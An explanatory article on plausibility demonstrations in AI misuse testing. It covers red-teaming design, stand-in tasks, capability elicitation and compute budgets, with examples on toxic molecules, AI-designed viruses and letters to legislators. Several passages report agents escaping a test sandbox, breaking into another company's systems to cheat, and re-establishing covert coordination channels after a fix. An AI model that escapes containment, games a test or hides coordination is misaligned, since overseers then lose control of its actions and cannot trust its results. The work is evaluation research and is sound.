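# Plausibility demonstrations in AI misuse research: showing that a model can do something harmful at least once

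## What a plausibility demonstration is

A plausibility demonstration is a test result showing that an AI system did a particular harmful task, or an agreed harmless substitute for it, at least once. Researchers who study AI misuse need these results because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. Developers train large models on data instead of programming them line by line, and often learn what a model can do only by testing it. When someone worries that a chatbot could write malicious software or impersonate voters, a successful attempt is usually the first solid evidence that it can.

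The evidence matters because people act on it. Companies have cited the risk of misuse as a reason to restrict access to models, and legislators have cited it as a reason to regulate them. Some campaigners have wanted to stop development altogether.

The target behaviour is the harmful task being tested. The system under test is the model together with its tools, software, safeguards and any human helper. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers add to stop misuse. A model with its filters switched off is a different system under test from the product on sale, so a success with it does not show that a member of the public could get the same result from the product. Where the real task would be dangerous or illegal, testers use a stand-in task. Most demonstrations come from red-teaming, a practice borrowed from computer security in which testers probe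 a system as an adversary would, looking for harmful capabilities or outputs.

### Three questions about a misuse

The word "plausibility" comes from *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), which sets out a scheme for judging how likely a given misuse is. Josh Goldstein works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Girish Sastry wrote the paper while at OpenAI. They call the AI system X and the malicious use Y, and split the problem into three stages.

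| Stage | Usual methods | Uncertainty it reduces | Uncertainty it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: can X do Y at all? | Red-teaming, by people or by other models | Whether the misuse is feasible | Whether X is worth an offender's while, given the alternatives |
| Performance: how well does X do Y? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | Quality, reliability, cost, ease of use, gain over other tools | Who will try it, and how they will fare against defences |
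| Observed use: do people use X for Y? | Monitoring by providers, journalism, incident databases | What offenders do in practice | Cases nobody detected; later systems and later offenders |

A positive result in a plausibility test can be very weak evidence of real risk. Suppose a company fears that its model could talk people into some political view. The first test is whether the model can express that view at all, and a positive result leaves nearly all of the company's concerns unresolved. An offender cares about uplift, which is how much better people do at the task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. If a web search turns up the same dangerous instructions as the chatbot, the chatbot adds little, however reliably it produces them. Plausibility tests come first largely because red-teamers can run them quickly and before release, whereas measuring uplift is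 slow and expensive.

Observed use can correct testers' guesses about how people will misuse a model. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities. But offenders conceal themselves, and those who get caught may differ systematically from those who don't, so an empty incident database offers little reassurance.

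### Why one success outweighs many failures

"This system can do Y" is an existence claim, which is true if at least one possible attempt succeeds, using any prompt, any tools the tester might attach, and any number of retries. A single genuine success is therefore enough to refute the claim that the system cannot do Y. Proving that claim would require showing that every possible attempt fails. Nobody can list all the possible attempts, so even after a thousand failures, the next one might work.

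This matters in practice because small changes in approach can make a real difference to what a model does. Goldstein and Sastry cite a finding that putting the words "Take a deep breath" before a request improved performance. They call the general difficulty the capability elicitation problem, where elicitation means working to get the best performance out of a model. Deciding when to stop trying is also hard.

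Failed attempts are still some evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails even after testers train it further on that task, it is unlikely to succeed in its ordinary form. Such failures can justify quite high confidence, but they never prove that the model is incapable. A developer who reports that "the model cannot do this" has usually shown only that some people, with some budget, did not get the model to do it.

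A single success shows only that the tested system, in the configuration the testers used, can do the harmful thing. The result may not carry over to a model with different training or safeguards. It also doesn't show how often the system would succeed, since one success in ten thousand attempts proves that it can just as well as one in two.

Goldstein and Sastry accept evidence short of strict proof that X can do Y. Success at tasks close to Y can be enough. For example, a system that generates novel harmless chemical formulas might plausibly generate harmful ones too. They would also allow a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges, so a system that falls slightly short of Y may still count as plausible if further training could enable it to do Y. They say the threshold for "plausible enough" is a judgement, and no standard measurement exists for it.

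The loosening is hard to avoid, since testing the real behaviour would sometimes mean committing a crime. But success at a stand-in task shows only that the system can do the stand-in. Concluding that it can also do the target behaviour takes a further argument, roughly that the two tasks call for the same skills, and a sceptic can reject that argument without disputing the test. "Plausible" can thus mean that the system did Y, that it did something near Y, or that it failed but looked close, and anyone relying on the word should find out which is meant.

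### What the result does not measure

When a tester asks a model to do something harmful and it complies, the tester learns about the model's capability, but not about its tendency to do such things unprompted. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the distinction in terms of misalignment, a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because a perfectly obedient model will help a criminal, and a misaligned model may be too weak to hurt anybody.

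A single incident can provide evidence of both capability and tendency. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This was far stronger evidence of capability than most demonstrations provide, and it was also evidence of tendency, because nobody had asked the models to attack that company. An ordinary plausibility demonstration provides no evidence of tendency, because the tester supplies the bad intention.

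A plausibility demonstration also doesn't show how severe a misuse would be. People commonly treat risk as a combination of how likely a misuse is and how bad it would be, and CSET, the Georgetown centre, states in its March 2025 summary of the framework that the three stages address only likelihood. The word "plausible" can apply both to a fairly mild misuse that is easy to demonstrate and to a catastrophic one that is barely feasible. Observed cases give some idea of the harm done, but a single laboratory success gives almost none.

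### One example through the three stages: letters to legislators

One mild misuse of a language model is having it write letters to elected representatives and passing them off as the views of real constituents. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University studied this in 2020 and describe the work in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

Kreps and Kriner had student assistants write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on those letters and had it write new ones. Some of the new letters could pass for a voter's. In another, the writer was named Rebecca Johnson but claimed to be a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Bad letters like this don't weaken the plausibility demonstration, because it requires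 only one good letter.

Kreps and Kriner wrote a program that sent 32,398 emails to state legislators across the United States, alternating between letters written by humans and by AI. Goldstein and Sastry give the number of legislators as 7,132. Kreps and Kriner measured whether each office replied, assuming that busy staff would not answer a message that was plainly robotic. Overall, the response rates differed by 2%. They were nearly identical on gun control and health care. AI letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and about 4% fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

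That is good evidence that GPT-3 could write letters that legislative offices would answer, but weaker evidence that it would have been useful to a manipulator. A reply shows only that somebody in the office thought the letter deserved one, not that the letter changed a vote. The experiment also compared GPT-3 with students writing letters one at a time, which is not how people fake public opinion in bulk. When the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, took comments on internet rules in 2017, a single college student submitted seven million with an automated script. Repetition exposed the bulk campaigns, as only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language model's main advantage to such a person would be variety at scale, and the experiment did not measure that advantage. Kreps and Kriner pointed out that somebody would have to read the output and remove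 errors like the Rebecca Johnson one, which reduces the labor saved. They expected such errors to become rarer as models improved.

Evidence of observed use is harder to interpret. In June 2025, the board of the Los Angeles region's air-pollution authority rejected rules to phase out gas-powered heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. The agency's security team wrote to a small sample of the senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The agency considered five answers too few to draw a conclusion. After the article was published, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that AI had not written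 the letters in this campaign, though clients were using the AI tool in others. He declined to explain how the company had generated the letters.

Other cases have the same gap. A second Los Angeles Times article, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), describes a campaign aimed at the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. Ten people disowned letters bearing their names, and the business group behind the campaign also denied using AI. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece hostile to the gas industry, reports that elected officials in North Carolina checked some of the emails CiviClick had delivered in support of a gas pipeline in 2025. Some of the supposed senders had never heard of the emails.

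The AI's part was much clearer in a case from August 2026. A campaign site offered to help Californians write to their attorney general about a film-studio merger. One visitor who opposed the merger typed a line thanking him for trying to block it. By her account in The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, the site returned a draft in her name that included an invented memory of being out of work and urged him to drop his opposition. The founder of the software company calls such letters "AI-assisted" and says they help people tell real stories. The visitor could read the draft, and it would go out only if she sent it.

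None of these cases establishes both that AI wrote the letter and that the person named on it never agreed to it. Most also concern regulators rather than legislators. The safest reading is that faked constituent mail exists, that software for writing it with AI is on sale, and that some of it is probably written with AI, though this is not yet well documented.

A large volume of machine-written mail is also not evidence of misuse in itself. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says a caseworker for a British Labour MP reported that half of the emails reaching her office involved AI, but those were from constituents getting help with their own grievances. California's legislature made the same distinction in August 2026, when it passed a bill that prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency but still lets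 people polish their own letters with a chatbot. Another Labour MP's staff have stopped answering automated "write to your MP" campaigns, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, so the reply rates of 2020 may be a poor guide to what machine-written letters would achieve now.

### Where the framework stops

Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their scheme reduces uncertainty only about misuses that somebody has thought of. If nobody asks whether a synthetic voice could cause accidents by breaking into air-traffic radio, nobody will test for it, and the absence of a result will look much like safety. For example, the 2020 experiment with letters tested whether a machine could pass for a constituent but didn't test whether it could reverse a real constituent's message.

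The three stages also don't always happen in order. Performance tests take so long that they may run alongside investigations of real use, and red-teamers may return to the first stage when real-world misuse reveals a behaviour they had not considered.

The most outdated limit of Goldstein and Sastry's framework is its assumption of a human user. They wrote mainly about people applying X to Y and said less about agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The framework's later stages depend on what offenders want, what else they could use and whether they have started. In the Hugging Face break-in, no offender had chosen the system as a tool, so there was no offender whose other options could be compared with it.

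## Turning a feared misuse into a test

The claim "AI can hack companies" might prompt a plausibility test, but it is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which AI, which companies or what counts as hacking. Someone who got a chatbot to guess an office printer's password could claim to have confirmed it, and a believer could dismiss any failure by pointing to a better model or a less secure company. Researchers have to make several decisions to turn it into a testable claim, and each decision limits what a success will show.

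### The offender and the harm

A general-purpose model can be misused in almost endless ways, so testers first have to decide which feared misuses are worth testing. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking relevant experts, looking at how people misused earlier technologies, consulting published lists of risks, tracking policymakers' concerns, and analysing high-risk systems for weak points.

The next step is to identify who would misuse the model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises developers to write a "threat profile" for each misuse before they train a model. The profile describes who might misuse the model, the harm they could cause, the chain of tasks leading to it, and which of those tasks the model could help with. One capability can appear in several profiles.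 For example, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service would both like software that finds security flaws, but they would use it differently.

Who the offender is matters because people start with different resources. CSIS compares these resources to the rungs of a ladder. A state laboratory already has money, equipment and trained staff, while a novice has almost none of them. A model that supplies one missing rung may be all the laboratory needs, but the novice would still be near the bottom.

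For the hacking claim, suppose the feared offender is a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills. It wants to copy a mid-sized company's customer records and demand money for them.

### The skills the harm requires

A group that steals a company's records for money has to pick the company, get into its network, find the computer that holds the records, copy them, and collect a payment without getting caught. A model might help a lot with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others. NIST warns that this is usually the case, and that harm often also depends on physical equipment or distribution that no model provides. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, since a model can write any amount of it but doesn't supply an audience that trusts the source.

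The target behaviour should be a task that currently stops the offender. A model would almost certainly pass a test of writing a menacing ransom note, but the result would be uninformative because criminals can already write one. For this group the obstacle is more likely to be getting from the edge of the network to the records.

Splitting the harm into separate tasks makes testing easier, but if testers give the model a clean starting point for each task, they haven't shown that it could reach those points by itself. A model that passes five separate tests may still fail when it has to use its own messy output from one task as the input to the next.

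### The success criterion

Next, testers have to define what counts as "doing" the target behaviour. They should set this criterion before the first attempt, because people who search thousands of outputs for something alarming will usually find it, and will then be tempted to decide that it was what they were testing for. A developer with a product to launch may instead be tempted to dismiss an uncomfortable success by deciding that the criterion was too lenient. NIST advises giving a red team a clearly defined task, a measure of success, and incentives to complete the task.

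The best criteria need little judgement to apply. In a hacking test, the testers can plant a file containing a random string on the target computer and count a success only if the AI system returns that string. Other tasks have no such check, so testers rely on expert graders, laboratory measurements or another computer model, and any errors in these affect the result.

The criterion also determines how close the test gets to the actual harm. Kreps and Kriner, for example, counted replies instead of changed votes.

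### The system under test

The description of the system has to cover the model's version, its tools, its computing budget, any active safeguards and any human help. An expert who helps the model whenever it gets stuck is part of the system, so the result shows what the model and the expert can do together.

Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on what the test is meant to find out. NIST suggests testing the bare model, the model with safeguards and the finished product, and looking for the lowest level of access at which the red team can reach its goal. Access can range from ordinary use over the internet to having the model's code and parameters. If the red team succeeds with the bare model but not with the product, the model has the capability and the safeguards are, so far, blocking it. That should worry a company that plans to release the model for anyone to download. The company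 has less reason to worry if the red team also fails with the bare model.

Testers can give themselves more access to a model than the public will have. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe evaluators using a model without safety training, and perhaps training it further, while customers get only monitored access. They think this advantage could justify assuming that testers have gotten as much out of the model as an offender would, at least where the danger is a human misusing it. But red teams are often at a disadvantage, because they may have less time or specialist knowledge than a serious offender. NIST's remedy is to give the team extra access or an easier version of the task.

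With these decisions made, the vague claim might become:

> The March release of the model retrieves a planted string from the records server of a simulated company network within 24 hours and $500 of computing, at least once in 20 attempts. The model runs as an agent with a command line, with its misuse filters off and no human help after the first instruction. The network has 50 computers and runs standard security software, with no staff on watch.

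The numbers are only illustrative. Unlike the original claim, the rewritten one can be proved wrong by a test. It is also much narrower, since it replaces "companies" with one simulated network that no staff are defending, and "AI" with one release that has its filters off. Twenty failures would refute this claim but would not show what a later release could do, so testers sometimes add a safety margin for future improvement.

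### What a stand-in task lets anyone conclude

The simulated network is a stand-in for a real company's, so any conclusion about real companies depends on how hard the simulated task is compared with the real one. For a success to carry over, the simulated task must be at least as hard as the real one, whereas for a failure to carry over, it must be no harder.

- To get from "it did the stand-in" to "it could do the real thing", the stand-in must be at least as hard as the real task in every respect that matters.
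- To get from "it failed the stand-in" to "it couldn't do the real thing", the stand-in must be something that anyone capable of the real task could also do.

NIST asks for stand-ins that are at least as easy as the real outcome, counting any difficulty that safeguards add. Barnett and Thiergart likewise require that success at the stand-in be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Both mainly want failure at the stand-in to be reliable evidence that a model would fail at the real task. But a plausibility demonstration relies on success, and success at an easy stand-in can overstate the danger. A system that gets through an undefended network might be caught within minutes on one with an alert security team.

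Even if the stand-in is easy, a model that fails it may still help someone cause the harm by a route that doesn't require the tested skill. Suppose the testers check only whether the model can break in through software flaws, and it can't. A criminal group might still use it to write convincing messages to employees until one of them gives up a password. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can sometimes rule out other routes in cases of human misuse, provided the testers understand the offender's options as well as the offender does. They see no clear way to do this for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes no human would think of.

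They want regulators to make developers publish and justify assumptions like these, submit them to outside experts, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so the proposal could stop a lot of work, and developers would have obvious reasons to resist it. Stating assumptions explicitly is useful even to people who reject the policy, because it gives a sceptic something specific to attack, such as "we assume that anyone able to rob a real network could also rob this one."

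Testers can use both kinds of stand-in, one after the other. NIST suggests starting with cheap tests that might show a model lacks the dangerous skill, and running more precise ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. It also warns that a danger suggested by cheap tests may disappear under more realistic conditions. Success on a cheap test is therefore a reason to run the more precise one, and it would be a mistake to publish it as though that had already been done.

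### Toxic molecules that existed only on a computer

A much-discussed 2022 demonstration shows how much a result can depend on its stand-in. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how its technology could be misused. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company, together with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, described what followed in a paper. Ekins recounts the episode and reproduces part of the paper in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

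The company had a program that proposed new molecules as possible medicines. It normally penalised molecules that another model predicted would be toxic. The team reversed this to reward predicted toxicity, and steered the search towards compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's chosen threshold. They included VX itself and other known chemical warfare agents, which the team identified by comparing structures with public databases. Many of the others were new, and some were predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

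The team did not make or test any of these molecules, or assess whether a chemist could make them. They judged success by scores from the same predictive models that had guided the search. This is weak evidence, because a search that rewards high predicted toxicity will find both molecules that are toxic and molecules that the models wrongly predict to be toxic. Urbina told Chemistry World that there would obviously be false positives, though he thought there was a real possibility that something in the set was more potent than VX.

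The rediscovered weapons are better evidence than the new molecules because VX is known to be lethal, while the new molecules' toxicity is only predicted. Urbina told Chemistry World that finding the known weapons showed the model had picked up on what was important for this type of toxicity. But the team had directed the search towards compounds similar to VX, so finding VX is less striking than it would have been in an undirected search.

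Turning a predicted molecule into a usable substance takes a great deal of chemistry. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that in many cases there is still a substantial gap between computer-generated structures and compounds that chemists can make and that work. The review covers ordinary medicines, where researchers have many advantages. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Kosal, an outside expert, says that making and safely handling toxic compounds takes sophisticated expertise even when they are well known, and is harder when nobody has studied their properties.

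The demonstration established that a drug-design program, with a small change to its goal, could quickly produce a large number of molecules that a model predicts to be highly toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another review, likewise concludes that the team showed how easy the program was to redirect and how many molecules it found, but that the toxicity of the particular structures remains unproven. The stronger claim, that the program designed new chemical weapons, requires the predictions to be accurate and the molecules to be makeable, and checking either would have meant trying to produce nerve agents.

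Staff at Spiez Laboratory call the result a wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), but they point out that an offender would find the traditional agents easier to produce than new ones. Invernizzi is an author of both papers, so the caveat comes partly from someone who reported the original finding. It attracted less attention than the 40,000 molecules, which newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered.

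### Sixteen working viruses out of 285

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, wanted to see whether AI could write the complete genome of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, so they built its designs in the laboratory. Their purpose was benign, as such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team released a manuscript in 2025, and the journal Science published the work in August 2026.

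The models, called Evo, learn from DNA sequences in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. McCarty recalls in *AI-Designed Phages* that the team behind Evo 2 had earlier used it to design a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes. As with Urbina's molecules, nobody had built or tested these designs.

This time the researchers used a physical test, counting a design only if the virus built from it stopped bacteria from growing. They then checked the sequences of the viruses that did. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested worked, though a plausibility demonstration needs only one.

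They matter a good deal to anyone measuring how well the models design viruses, though 285 may be the wrong number to divide by. The models had generated thousands of sequences, and software discarded most of them before anyone built anything. The working designs make up less than one in a hundred of all the sequences generated, but that isn't a true success rate either, since some of the discarded designs might have worked. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* puts the number of generated genomes at roughly 300, apparently counting only those that passed the filters.

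The experiment also tested much more than a model. The researchers had trained Evo further on related viruses and written their own software to judge its output, and they had the DNA synthesis and laboratory skills to build and screen hundreds of candidates. CSIS concludes that the result is poor evidence that a malicious novice could soon make a biological weapon, although AI might strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider.

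Some people have nonetheless treated the result as a proxy for a more dangerous capability. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 article, reports concern that similar methods might work on small viruses with the potential to cause a pandemic. That inference assumes the models would do as well on viruses that infect people. The researchers left such viruses out of the training data, worked from one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology, and used only harmless strains of bacteria. These choices made the experiment safe to run, but they also mean that the 16 viruses provide little evidence about human pathogens, though the concern may still be justified.

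### Who runs the test

A well-designed test can still go wrong if the wrong people run it. Goldstein and Sastry describe three arrangements for running tests, which differ in the testers' knowledge, access and incentives.

| Who tests | Expertise | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Strong on the model, often weak on the particular crime or weapon | Usually the fullest | May play down risks or avoid looking for new ones if they think the company wants to ship |
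| Outside contractors | Draws on many fields | What the company grants, often under a nondisclosure agreement | Less attached to the company's views, but may depend on its goodwill |
| Researchers under an independent overseer | Can combine specialists from several fields | What the company agrees to or the law requires | No product to ship, though funding can create other ties |

The best techniques for getting performance out of a frontier model often exist only inside the companies that build them, so an outsider may fail where an employee would have succeeded. But employees are short of time and prone to groupthink, and machine-learning engineers may not know what a poisoner or a fraudster finds difficult.

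Contractors can fill that gap and raise the alarm if a company releases something too early, provided their contracts let them. Goldstein and Sastry want researchers to find out whether nondisclosure agreements deter people from speaking up. They mention proposals to protect good-faith testers from legal action and from losing their accounts. They also suggest paying outsiders who find the worst problems, as software companies do for security flaws. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI now has a $50,000 bounty programme in which vetted applicants try to break its biological safeguards. Paying for results counters the incentive to find nothing, but it gives testers a reason to present a near miss as a success, so the criterion should be set in advance and someone else should apply it.

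An independent overseer could be an industry body or a government institute. It might vet a researcher once so that three companies don't each have to, and set rules on confidentiality and dangerous findings. It might also run tests itself, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, crash-tests cars. Goldstein and Sastry think these arrangements can coexist, with government handling a few mandatory tests and companies overseeing a larger number of lower-risk ones.

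But independence is a matter of degree. In late 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. One of its two aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to the Hindustan Times, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the money for a lab that has reason to scrutinise their models. This won't necessarily bias its findings, and the companies' involvement may bring better access. Readers of those findings would still want to know who could withhold the money and who decides what the lab publishes.

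### Keeping the test from doing harm

Some tests are too dangerous or too cruel to run realistically. NIST's examples are making a volatile substance, generating sexual images of real people without their consent, and harming real people. A stand-in avoids the worst harms, but it can still create something an offender would want, such as a list of toxic molecules. The team behind the 2022 demonstration withheld details of its method, and Ekins has since asked whether the work should have happened at all. He recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting and planning how to share the results or keep them private.

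Tests of AI agents also carry the risk that the agent may act outside the test. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations. The Hugging Face break-in began with an escape from isolation, whereas in some of the other cases the developers had misconfigured the evaluation. The difference matters less to the affected organisation than to anyone assigning blame, since an agent in a misconfigured test may be carrying out its task against a target the testers never meant to leave within reach.

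OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the break-in, according to a timeline cited by CSIS. Models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat, although nobody had told them to carry out any cyber operation. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had re-established their means of communication, which they later used during the break-in.

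Evaluators used to regard an imperfect copy of the real world mainly as a limitation. After the containment failures, CSIS now argues that tests should not perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. It also lists containment and network controls among the safeguards that highly capable models need. When a test is less realistic, its conclusion depends more on the argument that the test task resembles the real one.

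In the hacking test described earlier, the testers should cut the simulated network off from the internet themselves rather than rely on an instruction telling the agent to stay inside. They should check that the task has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task can score only by cheating. Separate attempts shouldn't share storage or message channels unless cooperation is part of the test. Someone needs the authority to stop the run when the agent does something unexpected, and to keep it stopped until the testers understand why. The written description of the system under test should also include the containment, because an agent that can reach the open internet has tools and information that a sealed one lacks.

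## Getting a first success and checking that it is real

Suppose the testers run the simulated break-in five times and the agent fails each time. They may then get a success by rewording the instructions, raising the budget or attaching better tools. But each of these changes alters the system being tested, so the claim has to be that the model succeeded with that specific help.

### What testers can change

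| Change | Why it can help | What a success then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Models can fail under one phrasing and succeed under another | The model did it when asked this way |
| Retries | Luck gets more chances | The model did it at least once in this many attempts |
| Tools | Search engines and specialist software supply facts and skills | The model and these tools did it together |
| Computing budget | The agent has longer to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes | The model did it at this cost |
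| Further training | Good examples or rewards bring out or add an ability | A retrained version did it, so an offender would have to be able to retrain the model |
| Expert help | A person spots errors and chooses the next step | A model and an expert did it together |
| Automated red-teaming | Another model tries far more requests than people could | Some request works, though a person might never have found it |

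Rewording the prompt is the change that takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest way to give away the answer by accident. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) rules out prompts that effectively supply the ability being tested. For a task of translating French words, it would allow a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that includes a French–English dictionary.

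Tools raise a similar problem. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical flaws in real web applications. One team of agents had an existing program that automatically finds and exploits a common kind of database flaw. When the team had no description of the target flaw, 68% of its successes came from getting into databases, compared with none for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. The researchers attribute the difference to the program. The model still had to run the program correctly and use what it found, but it deserves only part of the credit for the break-in.

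Retries help an offender only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. In the hacking test, finding the planted string shows that an attempt succeeded. But a novice with five chemical procedures, one of them correct, would not know which to follow. If an expert picked out the correct one after the test, the result depends partly on the expert.

Automated red-teaming uses one model to search for requests that make another misbehave. Goldstein and Sastry think it is promising because judging an output is often easier than producing one, and because machines can easily generate the long, tedious lists of test cases that some security work needs. It also eases a shortage of human red-teamers. But a success after a million machine-written requests matters much less if offenders can't run a similar search.

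A carefully worded result includes all these conditions. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that in its set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers commonly use them to measure how much computing a model is allowed.

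### When the agent keeps failing

Repeated failure may reflect too little effort by the researchers rather than the model's inability. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this difference by creating models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden.

Researchers trained each model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone testing the model without the password would have concluded that it was bad at programming or mathematics. They then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training, without using the password.

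On tasks that called for long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on other kinds.

When the examples were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. If the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, they could reward good answers instead, which recovered most of the ability unless the examples were too poor.

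This is good news for testers who have expert examples, but misuse testers may not have any, since writing a set of correct answers for a dangerous task is itself dangerous. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their method may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. In 2024 they worked with small models and hid the models' abilities by a method they understood. Their experiments did not measure what a model gains from tools or a bigger budget.

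More recent measurements suggest that the token budget alone can determine whether testers see a success. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, published tests that let agents run much longer than usual on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, which may be why evaluators had long assumed a larger budget made little difference. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the budget, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

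AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis, covers more subjects and more models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

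One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A team that capped its agents at 10 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do it.

A larger computing budget doesn't help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, hacking tests are unusually sensitive to budget, while tests of whether a model can give sound laboratory advice may depend more on wording, training or expert help. AISI also notes that results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, suggest the gains may not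 continue for all software tasks.

Cost is a poor reason to stop early in a small test. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The total becomes large when evaluators need many tasks and repeats to measure a reliable success rate, but finding a single success takes far fewer of both.

### Safety margins and when to stop

Even a thorough team may fail to get a success from a model that someone else later improves, so testers may count a near miss as plausible if it falls within a safety margin. Goldstein and Sastry suggest basing the size of the margin on how much models have gained in the past from changes made after their initial training, such as further training on the task.

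For example, a developer might worry about an attack that would take a human expert ten hours, when its model manages only two-hour tasks on a small budget. Going by AISI's figures, a budget twenty times as large could close that gap, so the developer would be unwise to tell the public that the model can't carry out the attack. But if the two-hour result already came from the larger budget, the developer can't count the same gain again and would have to argue from some other improvement, such as better tools.

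The kind of near miss matters as well as its size. An agent that was making steady progress when its budget ran out might succeed with a larger one, but an agent that got equally far and then repeated the same useless step for hours may not. Almost any failure can look like a near miss to someone alarmed enough, so testers should decide before the test how close counts as a near miss. They should also report the result as a near miss, because it rests on a forecast that readers may reject.

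AISI and Irregular have each proposed a way to decide when more computing has stopped being worthwhile. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether bigger budgets have stopped letting a model solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats it as a lower bound. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost should fall as bigger budgets allow more successes, then rise once the extra money mostly prolongs hopeless runs. The lowest point is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to avoid overspending.

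Neither proposal quite fits a team still waiting for its first success. The cost per success has no value until there is one. A score that stays at zero looks flat, but The Last Ones would have produced a flat line too, up to 30 million tokens. Such a team needs to measure partial progress, such as how many of the computers on the way to the planted string the agent has got into. For the hacking test, a stopping rule might be:

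1. Start with the budget the feared offender could afford, and make the agreed number of attempts.
2. If they all fail, double the budget and record how far the agent gets, even when it doesn't finish.
3. Keep doubling while the agent gets further each time.
4. When two doublings in a row bring no progress, try each of the other kinds of help at least once, including better tools, expert advice and further training on good examples.
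5. If nothing helps, stop, and publish a list of what the team tried.

The first step alone can settle the narrow claim about $500 and 20 attempts, though 20 failures do not rule out a success rate above one in ten. The other steps test the broader claim that no reasonable amount of effort would make the model succeed. The search ends as soon as the model achieves a real success.

### Ways a success can be false

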